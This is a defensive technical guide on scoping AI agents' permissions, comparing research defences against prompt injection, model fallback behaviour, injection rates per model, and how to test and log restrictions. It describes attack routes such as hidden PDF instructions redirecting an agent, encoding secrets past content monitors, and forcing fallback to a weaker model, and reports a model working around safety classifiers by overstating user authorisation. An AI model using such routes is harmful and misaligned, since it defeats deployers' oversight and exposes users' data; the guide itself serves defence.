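Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's system, AgentCap, ties each signed token to one agent and one session, and a gateway checks that the token has uses left, hasn't expired and hasn't been revoked. In their sample banking policy, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and permits one call. The agent must already hold a token for checking the balance. The recipient must also appear in trusted text, such as the user's request, so AgentCap refuses an account number that appears only in a document the agent has read.

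In AgentCap, an agent can pass part of its authority to a worker, but the worker must get no more uses or time than the agent has, and fewer further handovers. The action and the resource must stay the same. An orchestrator therefore can't narrow a token for the whole repository to the `checkout` folder, although it could with a macaroon. AgentCap would have to issue a token for that folder initially. Issuing and checking a token each take less than 0.1 milliseconds.

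### How well these systems stop attacks

The researchers tested their systems in different ways, so the percentages below can't be used to rank the systems. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents do office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while reading text with hidden instructions.

| System | Test | Attacks that succeed without it | Attacks that succeed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muruaga's | AgentDojo, sending data or money out | 75–100% | 0% |
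| Muruaga's | AgentDojo, deleting things | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Muruaga's | AgentDojo, changing records | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| AgentCap | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% |
| AgentCap | AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% |
| DelegateGuard | 45 conversations between agents | 84% | 20% |
| Iyer and Babu's | 240 attacks on each of seven models | 25% | 0% |

Muruaga's test is the hardest on the defence because it inserts the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the results don't depend on how well the model resists the hidden instruction. The defence relies on a complete list of forbidden combinations, such as reading a confidential document and then sending an external email. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list for InjecAgent, 39.9% of the data-stealing attacks succeeded. The lists had between three and nine pairs for each set of tools. An attacker can also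 get around the lists by spreading the steps over several sessions, because the system keeps no record of earlier actions once a session ends.

AgentCap's results come from a single run per setting, against attacks that didn't adapt to the defence. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies from the benchmark's tool and task descriptions before the runs. A company can't see its employees' tasks in advance, so its policies would probably fit less well. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o used tool-call arguments the policy had left unprotected. Others aimed only to change the text of the answer, which no check on tool calls can prevent.

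DelegateGuard also blocked every attack in a simpler test with 45 cases, in which two small models proposed the attacker's action 42 and 44 times. But each attack involved an action outside the worker's grant, so any correct implementation would have blocked them all. The conversations in the table are more informative because some of their attacks stayed within the grant.

Iyer and Babu hide risky tools until the agent needs them and has authorisation. An agent answering an email doesn't see the sending tool until a trusted step has confirmed the recipient, so it can't call the tool before then. They compared this with a filter that shows whichever tool the task needs next, even without authorisation. That filter let through exactly 25% of attacks on every model, from Claude Opus 4 to Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. It exposed a dangerous tool too early in a quarter of the tasks, so the result is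 little evidence about the models themselves. The test does support the claim that a hidden tool is safe whichever model is running. The protection fails if hostile text can forge the confirmation.

IntentCap isn't in the table because Zheng and colleagues replayed recorded events instead of running complete attacks. Their checker accepted none of 3,746 security-sensitive events that would have been unsafe. They left tests against adaptive attackers for later work.

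### Who writes the scope

An administrator can write limits for three worker types in an afternoon, but can't write a separate scope for every bug. Something else has to work out which permissions each task needs, and a language model is the obvious candidate.

Two comparisons with Progent, another system that restricts agents' tool calls, suggest that agents can complete fewer tasks when a model writes the policies. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao had GPT-4o write Progent's policies during each task. Without attacks, agents completed 68% of tasks, compared with 78% under AgentCap's hand-written policies. The generated policies often permitted only the arguments that the model had expected, so they blocked legitimate calls. Muruaga tested Progent with hand-written policies, using a different model, and found that agents completed about as many tasks as with Muruaga's own system. The lower completion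 rate therefore seems to come mainly from the generated policies, not from how Progent enforces them.

Fixed rules are more predictable. DelegateGuard uses a template for each kind of task, such as summarising a contract, so a reviewer can read every scope in advance. But a mistake in a template affects every task that uses it. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one external address to the templates, as somebody might for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded even though DelegateGuard enforced the templates correctly. When they left out the permission to send results, DelegateGuard blocked all 45 legitimate tasks.

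IntentCap combines a model's flexibility with fixed rules. A model proposes a short-lived scope, and an ordinary program accepts or rejects it. The program doesn't judge whether the proposal seems sensible. It checks where each value came from:

| Source | What it may decide |
|---|---|
| User's request | Goal, selected files, destinations and approvals |
| Workflow instructions | Which procedure the agent may follow |
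| Tool's description | How to call the tool and which credential it uses |
| Data read during the task | Content only, such as the figures in a table |

Suppose a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs into a spreadsheet and report the result as an issue in a named repository. Hidden text in one PDF tells the agent to use the attacker's repository instead, and the model proposes filing the issue there. The program checks the user's request for that repository's name, doesn't find it and rejects the proposal. Text from the PDF can still go into the spreadsheet.

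The checker needs to separate the sources. When Zheng and colleagues treated all four as equally trusted, it accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused (94%). But if a user writes "the usual repository" without giving a name to copy, the strict rule would probably make the program reject even a correct guess.

The example company uses a similar division. Administrators set the limit for each worker type, the employee's request form sets the request's authority, and the orchestrator proposes what the task needs. The launcher then calculates the intersection of the three. If the orchestrator proposes too much, the other two limits still apply. If it proposes too little, the coder gets stuck, and someone will notice.

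### Leaks through permitted destinations

DelegateGuard's 20% in the results table is nine leaks out of 45 conversations, all in the same workflow. The worker had permission to post review comments in a code repository that outsiders could read, and it posted details of a secret vulnerability there.

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor of this kind can prevent such leaks. Their Proposition 1 covers any monitor that decides by looking at the holder, purpose, data labels, operation, destination and chain of grants, but not at a message's content or length. If the monitor authorises a destination that outsiders can observe, some sequence of permitted actions sends secret content there. The proof takes three steps:

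1. The destination is authorised, so there is a harmless message that the monitor permits.
2. Replace the text of that message with a secret, and leave everything that the monitor looks at unchanged.
3. The monitor has the same information as before, so it makes the same decision, and an outsider reads the secret.

The second step assumes that the secret can be sent under the same data label as the harmless message. This is true in the review workflow because a useful comment has to mention the vulnerability, and the monitor can't distinguish a careful one-sentence mention from the full details. In DelegateGuard's tests, the worker could also declare that its message contained no labelled data. If trusted software attached and preserved the labels, a monitor could at least stop secrets with a different label, such as a customer's address in a code review.

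Checking the content closes the gap but causes too many false alarms if a company applies it everywhere. Tran-Truong and colleagues compared both approaches on 26 attacks designed to test DelegateGuard's limits. DelegateGuard let three of the attacks leak data and blocked none of five legitimate tasks. A monitor that checked every outgoing message for the secret stopped all the leaks but blocked four of the five tasks, because their purpose was to deliver confidential data to the right person.

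The sensible design uses scopes for every action and content checks only for destinations that outsiders can read. Those checks will still miss some leaks. The one in this test searched for a known marker in the secret, so an agent could get past it by translating or encoding the text.

A company can also make the destination private. When the researchers treated every destination as internal, DelegateGuard's leaks fell to zero. The example company's merge requests are visible only to its staff. If it published the shop's code, the coder could keep writing to a private copy, and a developer could read the changes before publishing them. A third option is Muruaga's forbidden combinations, which can withdraw an agent's permission to post publicly once it has read something confidential. A coder that has to read confidential code before every fix couldn't work under that rule.

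### Shared credentials

A scope is useful only if the worker can't obtain a credential with wider access. OpenClaw workers have been able to obtain such credentials since at least May 2026, when OpenClaw loaded each worker's credentials from the agent that worker belonged to and added the main agent's credentials as a fallback. The documentation said that fully isolated credentials were "not supported yet".

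OpenClaw agents still aren't isolated from shared credentials. By September, an agent without its own credential fell back on a shared store instead of the main agent, and OpenClaw had no setting to isolate an agent from that store. A copy of OpenClaw's *Auth credential semantics* from 30 November describes the same behaviour. The agent reads the shared credential when it needs it, and OpenClaw doesn't copy the secret into the agent's own store. This reduces the number of places the secret could leak from, but the agent can still use it.

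These credentials are mainly sign-ins for model providers, so the fallback can defeat a restriction on models but doesn't give a worker more tools. Suppose a company runs OpenClaw behind a gateway that identifies each worker by its key, and the shared store holds an administrator's key that allows all 40 models. If somebody deletes the reader's key by mistake, OpenClaw can use the administrator's key instead. The gateway then lets the reader use all 40 models, and no error appears.

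OpenClaw's `--auth-env-only` option makes a one-off run ignore all stored credentials. For permanent agents, the company could keep the shared store empty, so that a missing key causes an error. If some agents need shared credentials, the company could run the sensitive agents in a separate installation.

Credentials for tools need the same care. If a deployer's password is in a file that the coder can read, the coder's scope no longer matters. Tran-Truong and colleagues add that workers need network restrictions, because a worker that can connect directly to the internet can bypass the monitor.

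### Blocked work and approval fatigue

Narrow scopes also stop agents from doing some legitimate work. Without any attacks, AgentCap reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents completed by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and by 7.2 with GPT-5.4. During attacks, Muruaga measured a loss of 13.9 points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and 8.6 points when software simulating a person approved those actions.

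A real person would be less reliable, because people who have to approve one harmless action after another tend to stop reading the requests. They may then approve an attacker's action along with the rest. None of the five research systems was tested for this approval fatigue, so their results don't show how many approvals a person can handle well.

The scopes have to cover most of the work. If the example company's agents fix 30 bugs a day with 40 tool calls per bug, they make 1,200 calls a day. Asking a person to approve each one would take up their whole day. If the scopes cover 98% of the calls, 24 remain, which a developer can read properly.

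The Model Context Protocol also warns that badly configured scopes may interrupt users often, and it advises servers to name all the missing scopes at once. Some programs offer no way to add a scope during a session. A Cursor user reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026) that a tool needed a scope they hadn't granted, and that they could add it only by logging out and repeating the whole consent process. This gives users a good reason to grant every scope the first time.

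It is often better to refuse an action without asking anyone. AgentCap tells the agent why it refused, so the agent can look for another way to do the task. This doesn't always work. In one of DelegateGuard's tests, the model responded to a refusal by trying again to send the same data to the same address.

Penalties for refused calls can also punish honest mistakes. AgentCap gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8 by default. A refusal multiplies the score by 0.7, and a normal action closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. The sample payment policy requires a score of at least 0.8. After one refusal the score is 0.56, and the agent needs 79 normal actions to get back to 0.8:

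**1 − 0.44 × 0.99⁷⁹ ≈ 0.801**

One wrong argument could therefore stop an agent from making payments for the rest of a task. A third refusal in a row lowers the score to 0.274, and AgentCap then revokes all the agent's permissions.

Contradictions in a policy block some work, and software can find them in advance. AgentCap's policy checker detected that no agent could delete a customer record under one sample policy, because the rules for that permission conflicted.

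The example company asks a person only when the request and the worker type both permit an action but the task's needs don't. If the discount bug turns out to involve a file outside the `checkout` folder, a developer sees the file's name and the proposed edit. As in Muruaga's system, the approval covers only that exact action in that session, and nobody can use it twice. The tool server refuses any action that the request or the worker type doesn't permit, without asking anyone. Once a week, an administrator reads the log of refusals and approvals. If developers keep approving edits to the same folder, the administrator adds it to the template for that kind of task.

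## Matching models to privileges, including after a fallback

When the coder asks to edit `checkout/cart.py`, the tool server checks the action, the folder and the time, but not which model proposed the edit. A hidden instruction that fails on one model may succeed on another, so the same tools are riskier on some models than on others. Permissions should therefore depend on both the worker type and the model. The deployer may release a build while the deployer is running on Opus 5, but it loses that permission if it moves to any other model.

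The five-part test includes the model. To fill in that part sensibly, the company needs to know how often prompt injection succeeds against each candidate model.

### Injection rates by model

Developers publish such rates in system cards, the reports on safety tests that accompany new models. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 gives these results for models that reason before they answer:

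| Test | Attempts per scenario | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks, 37 scenarios | 15 | 1.0% | 6.5% | 4.8% | – |
| Coding, older attacker, 40 scenarios | 200 | 9.26% | 9.70% | 2.68% | 0.3% |
| Coding, newer attacker, 40 scenarios | 200 | 56.87% | 86.87% | 90.93% | 19.47% |
| The same, with probes | 200 | 12.80% | 34.09% | 18.21% | 15.76% |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios | 200 | 0.07% | 2.50% | 0.18% | 2.25% |
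| Browser, 110 scenarios | 10 | 2.64% | 6.04% | 2.09% | 0.28% |
| The same, with auto mode | 10 | 0% | 0.09% | 0% | 0% |

The first row gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, and the other rows give the share of all attempts that succeed. The security company Gray Swan took the fixed attacks from its public competitions. Its attack program, Shade, produced the coding and computer-use attacks after practising on the same scenarios with earlier Claude models. Probes inspect each tool result for injected instructions before the model acts on it. Auto mode adds the classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

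More expensive models aren't consistently safer. Sonnet 5 costs less than the other three models and resisted attacks best in the browser and in both coding tests without probes. In computer use, however, attacks succeeded on it about 30 times as often as on Fable 5.1. Turning reasoning off raised the newer coding attacker's success rate against Sonnet 5 from 19.47% to 40.30%, but slightly lowered it against Opus 5. A company that tests a model with reasoning on should therefore run it with reasoning on.

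The attacker's skill can matter more than the choice of model. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.68% of the time with the older coding attacker and 90.93% with the newer one. Anthropic calls the newer test highly permissive, because real attackers rarely get to practise on the exact task or try 200 times without anyone noticing.

Safeguards around the model also account for some of the lowest attack success rates. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In the September tests, which used different scenarios, 2.09% of browser attacks succeeded on Opus 5 without safeguards and none with auto mode. A company that calls Opus 5 from its own software without those safeguards shouldn't expect every attack to fail.

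Attack success rates from different documents are hard to compare even for one model. The Decoder reports a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts with Gray Swan's fixed attacks, while the September card reports 4.8%, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Comparing developers is harder still. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's figure for instructions hidden in outside content, which implies that 2.87% of those attacks succeeded. OpenAI and Anthropic used different attacks, so the figure doesn't show which company's models are safer.

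Gray Swan also ran its fixed attacks on other developers' models. Within 15 attempts, the attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant of these models, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. This comparison is fairer, although some of those models may have had extra safeguards that the Claude models lacked. PromptArmor, which sells AI security, tested long office tasks in its *FrontierBreach* benchmark and reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider.

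### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

A model's injection rate matters less if the model never reads untrusted text. Zheng and colleagues cite two earlier designs built on this idea, Simon Willison's Dual LLM pattern (2023) and CaMeL, from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025). In CaMeL, one model plans and another reads untrusted text.

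The two models need different strengths. The planner holds the authority but reads no hostile text, so a company can choose it for its planning skill. The second model reads all the hostile text, and its injection rate determines how often it passes a wrong value to the plan. A wrong value can still do damage, for example if it specifies which build to release.

This design makes the choice of model matter much less for security, since CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests of five models. The choice still matters for completing tasks, because the restrictions reduced task completion less than average for the two strongest models.

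Partial separation gives much weaker protection. When Zheng and colleagues merged two of the four sources that IntentCap keeps apart, its checker accepted 43% to 50% of the events it should have refused, depending on the pair. Mixing sources can also cause accidents without an attacker. If a skill joins all the text from a PDF into one string, the planner may mistake a table heading for the name of the repository where it should file a report.

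Users can undo the separation by pasting a stranger's email into their own request, because the planner then treats the email as trusted text. IntentCap treats pasted documents of unclear origin as content only, so they can't set a destination or grant an approval.

The example company has a rough version of this design. Its reader sees the tickets but has no powerful tools, while its deployer has powerful tools but gets its instructions from a template. The coder fits the design less well because it has to understand what a stranger reported and can also change code, so its model's resistance to injection matters most. Anthropic's coding tests are a reason to run the coder on Sonnet 5 when a ticket comes from outside, and to save Opus 5 for bugs that the company's own staff report.

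### Data that some models may not receive

A model that resists injection well can still be a bad choice for confidential text if its provider stores prompts for longer than the company's contracts allow. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that customers must accept 30 days of data retention to use Fable. A zero data retention agreement would rule Fable out. A company without one may still have promised its customers that nobody stores their records, in which case only the company's own rules keep those records away from Fable.

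The company can write these rules as a third list, next to the lists of models and tools:

| Data | Models that may receive it |
|---|---|
| Public web pages | Any model on the worker's list |
| Tickets and source code | Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, through Bedrock |
| Complaints with medical details | Opus 5, through the direct connection to Bedrock |

A fallback model has to satisfy this list too. When a session changes models, the new model receives the conversation so far, including every document the agent has already opened. Removing the worker's tools after the switch would not protect those documents, so the software has to check the new model against all the data in the session before sending it the first request.

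### Fallback during an outage

Claude Code can change models because one is unavailable or because a safety filter has flagged a request, and the two mechanisms work differently.

A user or administrator can list backup models in the `fallbackModel` setting or the `--fallback-model` flag. Claude Code tries them in order and uses at most three. According to Anthropic, it switches when the main model is overloaded or unavailable, or returns another server error that retrying won't fix. Billing problems, failed logins and rate limits never cause a switch, so an attacker can't force one by using up the company's quota.

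A switch to a backup model lasts for one turn, and Claude Code tries the main model again on the next message. It ignores any backup that isn't on the allowlist. Workers use the same list of backups, and a worker's switch doesn't change the main session's model.

An administrator can easily overlook this setting. Claude Code doesn't confirm the backups at start-up, and `/status` doesn't show them, so the first visible sign is the notice that appears when it switches to one. The example company's inventory has a row for the gateway's fallbacks and needs another for this setting.

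When Amazon Bedrock refuses a request because the account isn't allowed to use the model, Claude Code also treats the refusal as an outage. If a company withdraws a faulty model on Bedrock, sessions connected directly to Bedrock may switch to a backup model instead of stopping. This is convenient for an agent that only reads, but an agent that deploys software would continue its release on a different model.

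### Fallback after a safety flag

Some Claude models run behind safety classifiers, which most often flag requests about cybersecurity and biology. Claude Code then repeats the request on another model, if there is one for that category:

| Model that was running | Cybersecurity flag | Biology flag |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, Fable 5, Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Sonnet 5 | Refusal |
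| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Refusal |

These are the targets on Anthropic's own API. On Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, the targets depend on which models the company has configured. If Claude Code can't identify a suitable one, the request ends in a refusal.

If the allowlist excludes the fallback model, Claude Code doesn't switch to it. The flagged request fails, and the session keeps its current model. The example company's allowlist includes Opus 5 but not Opus 4.8, so its agents already stop instead of moving to the older model.

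Text outside the developer's prompt can cause the switch. The first request of a Claude Code session includes the project's instruction file and the output of `git status`, and Anthropic warns that security or biology material in a repository can trigger the classifier by itself. Starting with `--safe-mode` leaves out the instruction file but not the Git status or the folder names. Someone who can add files to a repository may therefore be able to change the model before a developer asks for anything.

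Users can have Claude Code ask before each of these switches. The main session and its workers then behave differently:

| Situation | Main session | Worker started inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic switching | Stays on the new model until somebody changes it | Repeats the request on the new model, and the main session keeps its own |
| Asking first | Pauses for an answer, or refuses if nobody can answer | Fails and returns an error to the agent that started it |
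| No permitted target | Refuses and keeps its model | Fails |

When a worker fails, the agent that started it decides what to do about the unfinished task and might start another worker on a different model. That would defeat the purpose of asking the user before switching models. Before version 2.1.318, workers switched even if the user had chosen to be asked, so a company that relies on being asked should require at least that version. The example company runs each worker as its own session, so its workers follow the rules for a main session.

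After this kind of switch, a session also keeps its effort level, which controls how much the model reasons. For example, a session running Opus 5.5 at its default of medium stays at medium on Opus 4.8, whose default is high. Tests of a fallback model should therefore use the effort level it will run at after the switch.

### One model with two levels of access

Providers also restrict what their models may do for particular customers. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

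A test of Fable 5.1 doesn't fully apply to Mythos 5.1, or vice versa. Anthropic found that Fable with its fallbacks behaved slightly less well than Mythos alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. An allowlist entry should therefore specify the product and its safeguards, even when two products share a model.

Provider approval doesn't replace the company's own policy, because the provider approves a whole organisation, which may have dozens of workers. A security firm with access to Mythos should enable it only on the key of the worker that analyses malware, and not on the key of the worker that reads incoming mail. The model's own refusals are a weak backup. In 610 runs with malicious coding requests and no additional safeguards, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3%, which leaves about 59 runs it didn't refuse.

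The provider's filters also look for dangerous subjects, not unauthorised actions. An instruction to release an old build of a web shop mentions neither malware nor pathogens, so biology and cybersecurity filters aren't designed to stop it. Agents can also occasionally get around the filters. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, it found the model working around safety classifiers in under 0.01% of its answers, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

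### How much a fallback adds to the risk

Suppose prompt injection succeeds 0.5% of the time on a deployer's main model and 5% of the time on its fallback, which handles 2% of requests. If attacks are spread evenly over all requests, the average success rate is:

**0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 5% = 0.49% + 0.10% = 0.59%**

The fallback handles one request in 50 but accounts for about 17% of the successful attacks (0.10 ÷ 0.59). A company that looks only at the average attack success rate would see it rise from 0.5% to 0.59% and probably accept the increase.

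The average is misleading if attacks are more likely than ordinary requests to cause a switch. If *t* is the share of attacks that reach the fallback, the success rate is:

**0.5% + t × 4.5%**

Published tests show how far apart the two shares can be. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of tasks when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran its index of economically useful work. Fable 5.1 did so far more often during Anthropic's coding attacks:

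| Where the share comes from | Attacks that reach the fallback | Success rate in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The example's ordinary traffic | 2% | 0.59% |
| Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's tasks | 8% | 0.86% |
| Fable 5.1 under the newer coding attacker | 64% | 3.4% |
| Fable 5.1 under the older coding attacker | 95% | 4.8% |
| An attacker who can always trigger the switch | 100% | 5% |

In those coding attacks, the classifier probably triggered the fallback because the injected instructions, or the tasks around them, resembled hacking. Nobody designed the attacks to do this, but an attacker could add such text deliberately, so the company should plan for 5%.

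Repeated attempts widen the difference. If ten attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 4.9% on the main model and 40% on the fallback.

The tenfold gap in the example is invented, but the September card contains larger ones. In the newer coding test, every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. In the browser test, Opus 4.8 took over in 11% of the 1,100 attempts and accounted for 20 of the 29 successes. Attacks succeeded about 17% of the time after a switch and about 0.9% of the time without one.

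These figures don't prove that Fable 5.1 is nearly immune, because the classifier chose which requests the model answered and may have passed the most dangerous ones to the older model, Opus 4.8. Gray Swan's fixed attacks succeeded at about the same rate on both models, in one of 1,653 runs on Opus 4.8 and four of 5,471 on Fable 5.1. The models probably differed on the coding and browser attacks because those were developed on earlier Claude models, and so suited Opus 4.8. Real attackers can also develop attacks on the fallback model, because Anthropic publishes which model it is.

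### Keep, narrow or stop

After a switch, a worker can keep its permissions, continue with fewer, or stop. The right choice depends on what the worker could do if the new model followed a hidden instruction:

| Worker | After an outage | After a safety flag |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Keep: moves from Sonnet 5 to Haiku 5.5 | No switch: Anthropic lists no such filter for either model |
| Coder | Keep: moves from Opus 5 to Sonnet 5 | Narrow: restarts on Sonnet 5 and can't open merge requests |
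| Deployer | Stop | Stop |

The reader can keep its three tools because the company has already tested Haiku 5.5 as if it handled every ticket. The worst result is a poor summary, and the log correctly records which model wrote it.

An outage has nothing to do with the coder's task, and Sonnet 5 resisted injection better than Opus 5 in both coding tests, so the coder keeps its tools as well. A safety flag may mean that the bug concerns security, such as a flaw in the login page, or that somebody put an attack in the ticket. The launcher therefore ends the session and starts a new coder on Sonnet 5. The new coder can still edit files and run tests, but a developer sees the flag, reads the changes and opens the merge request.

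Restarting the coder has two advantages over changing the permissions of a running one. The launcher issues a new scope in the usual way, so the tool server doesn't have to track which model is active. The new session also starts without the old conversation, which may contain the hostile text. The ticket's summary can still carry that text into the new session, so the new coder has fewer permissions.

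A company that narrows permissions inside a running session should keep them narrow until the worker finishes, even if the main model returns sooner. After an outage, Claude Code goes back to the main model on the next message, but everything the fallback model wrote stays in the conversation. If the fallback model followed a hidden instruction, the main model may treat the result as its own earlier plan.

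The deployer has no backup model, and the launcher never passes it the `--fallback-model` flag. If a settings file adds a backup anyway, the gateway refuses requests to that model, because the deployer's key permits only Opus 5. Stopping halfway through a release could leave the shop partly updated, so the company keeps a rollback script that an employee can run without any model.

Under these rules, anyone can slow the company down by filling a ticket with hacking terms, which can get a coder on Opus 5 flagged and force a developer to open the merge request by hand. The orchestrator also runs on Opus 5, so a flagged summary can stop a request before the coder starts. The company accepts these delays because a developer can close a nuisance ticket in a minute. It also limits how many tickets a customer can file per day.

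## Testing and monitoring the restrictions

The example company now has restrictions in its launcher, gateway, tool server, Claude Code settings and Bedrock policy. If one of them is missing or wrong, the agents usually keep working and nobody notices. The company therefore has to test the restrictions by sending forbidden requests and checking that they fail.

### The test plan

The test plan includes at least one forbidden request for every routing source, every missing arrow in the delegation graph and every limit in a scope. It also includes permitted requests, because a system that refused everything would otherwise pass every test.

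| What the tests cover | Forbidden requests | Permitted requests |
|---|---|---|
| Routing sources | 23 | – |
| Agents and models | 6 | 6 |
| One agent starting another | 13 | 3 |
| Agents and tools | 37 | 11 |
| Sequences of workers | 4 | 3 |
| Limits in the coder's scope | 12 | 5 |
| **Total** | **95** | **28** |

Most of these numbers follow from the policy. Four agents and 12 tools make 48 pairs. The company permits 11 of them, so in 37 tests an agent tries a tool it shouldn't have. The scope tests include a 41st edit, a 21st test run, a second merge request and an action after the hour has ended.

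The routing sources take more work. The inventory has 14 rows, including the one for backup models, but some rows cover several sources. For example, `/model`, `--model` and `ANTHROPIC_MODEL` share a row but need separate tests, because Claude Code doesn't respond to an unlisted model the same way for all three. Splitting such rows gives 19 sources. Anthropic's list of places where the allowlist applies includes four more that were missing from the inventory: `ANTHROPIC_DEFAULT_MODEL`, `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBAGENT_MODEL`, fast mode and the advisor, a second model that the agent can consult during a task.

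The tester should write down the correct result before each test, because a correct result isn't always an error message:

| Where the tester names an unlisted model | Correct result |
|---|---|
| `ANTHROPIC_DEFAULT_MODEL` | Claude Code ignores the variable |
| Skill that runs in the main session | Claude Code ignores the name and uses the session's model |
| Advisor, in a settings file | The session runs without an advisor |
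| Advisor, in a launch flag | Claude Code exits with an error |
| Fast mode, if it would switch to an unlisted Opus model | Claude Code refuses to turn it on |

A forbidden request can also fail for the wrong reason, such as an expired login or a misspelled model name. To rule this out, the tester pairs the forbidden request with a permitted one that differs in only one detail. If the deployer's key works with Opus 5 and fails with Haiku 5.5, the model list almost certainly caused the failure.

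Tests of a worker's scope should send tool calls directly to the tool server, using that worker's credentials. If the tester instead asks the coder to edit the payments code and the model declines, the test doesn't show whether the server would have refused the edit. Tests of the deployer should run on a copy of the shop, in case a forbidden call goes through.

Each layer also needs its own test. When somebody requests a deployer on Haiku 4.5, Claude Code replaces the model with Opus 5, so the request never tests the gateway or Bedrock. The tester has to request Haiku 4.5 directly from the gateway with the deployer's key, and then directly from Bedrock with the gateway's credentials. Otherwise, the Bedrock policy could be missing for months, and the company would find out only when the other two layers failed.

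### Checking that the settings loaded

Before running the tests on a machine, the tester should confirm that Claude Code has loaded the company's settings. The `claude doctor` command lists entries that Claude Code rejected as invalid. According to Anthropic, if a typing mistake makes the whole `availableModels` value invalid, Claude Code treats it as an empty list, so only the Default option works, but if the mistake makes the settings file invalid JSON, Claude Code applies nothing from the file.

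An invalid `requiredMinimumVersion` also has no effect, because Anthropic doesn't want a bad update to stop Claude Code from starting everywhere. The example company depends on this setting to block versions that ignore exact matching, so a typo in the version number could let in models it hasn't approved. The test plan should include an attempt to start an old version.

The company repeats the whole test plan after every update to Claude Code, the gateway or a model, and after every policy change. Updates can change a test's correct result as well as break things. For example, Claude Code used to reject `/model opus` if the list excluded the newest Opus, even when it permitted an older one. Since version 2.1.205, it selects the older one. Cloud services can change without a new version number, so a weekly run is also sensible.

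### What to log

Tests cover only the requests that somebody thought of, so the company also needs a record of what its agents do every day. Each record should include these fields:

- **Requested model**: the name or alias that the user, agent or file asked for
- **Resolved model**: the name that the software sent to the provider after applying aliases, lists and routing
- **Served model**: the name in the provider's answer
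- **Routing source**: the setting, argument, default or rule that decided the model
- **Upstream provider**: the company or server that answered
- **Worker and parent**: the agent that made the request and the agent that started it
- **Scope**: the worker's permissions at that moment
- **Decision**: whether the request was allowed, and which rule decided

The name of the served model is worth recording because most substitutions come from ordinary fallbacks, where the provider gives the correct name. A dishonest provider can give a false name, and only comparing outputs might detect this.

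The main standard for such records comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for logs, measurements and traces. A trace links the records of all the steps in one request. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* names the fields for agents. Anthropic's *Monitoring* describes what Claude Code can export in OpenTelemetry's formats. Both cover only part of the list:

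| Field | OpenTelemetry | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Requested model | No separate field | No separate field |
| Resolved model | `gen_ai.request.model` | `model` |
| Served model | `gen_ai.response.model` | No separate field in traces |
| Routing source | None | None |
| Upstream provider | `gen_ai.provider.name`, `server.address` | `gen_ai.system`, which is always `anthropic` |
| Worker and parent | Agent's name and ID, with the parent shown by the trace | `agent_id`, `parent_agent_id` |
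| Scope | None | None |
| Decision | None | Accept or reject, for tool calls |

OpenTelemetry warns that the provider name in a record may differ from the actual provider, because the software writing the record sets the name based on the information it has. In Claude Code, the name is the same whether the answer comes from Anthropic or Bedrock.

The standard is also unfinished. In June 2026 OpenTelemetry moved its conventions for generative AI into a separate repository, which had no official release by 21 August, according to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026). Arthur's *Best Practices for Building Agents Recap* describes OpenInference as another convention within OpenTelemetry, designed for language models and agents. Whichever convention a company chooses, it should expect field names to change and add its own fields for the routing source, scope and decision.

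### Filling the gaps in Claude Code's logs

Claude Code records the worker and parent IDs only for workers that start inside a session. The example company runs each worker as its own session, so both fields would be empty. Its launcher instead sets `OTEL_RESOURCE_ATTRIBUTES` to add the worker's type and the request's number to every event. It also passes each non-interactive session a trace ID through the `TRACEPARENT` variable to place the worker's steps in the same trace as the employee's request.

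That trace would normally stop at the gateway. When requests go to a custom address, Claude Code leaves out the header that identifies the trace, because some proxies reject unfamiliar headers. The company turns the header back on with `CLAUDE_CODE_PROPAGATE_TRACEPARENT=1`.

Claude Code's record of a permission decision is often too vague for an investigation. It lists the source as `config` whether the decision came from a managed rule, a developer's own rule, an earlier approval in the same session or a tool that is always safe. It also uses `config` when the request for a person's approval fails. The company's tool server therefore writes its own record, which includes the exact rule.

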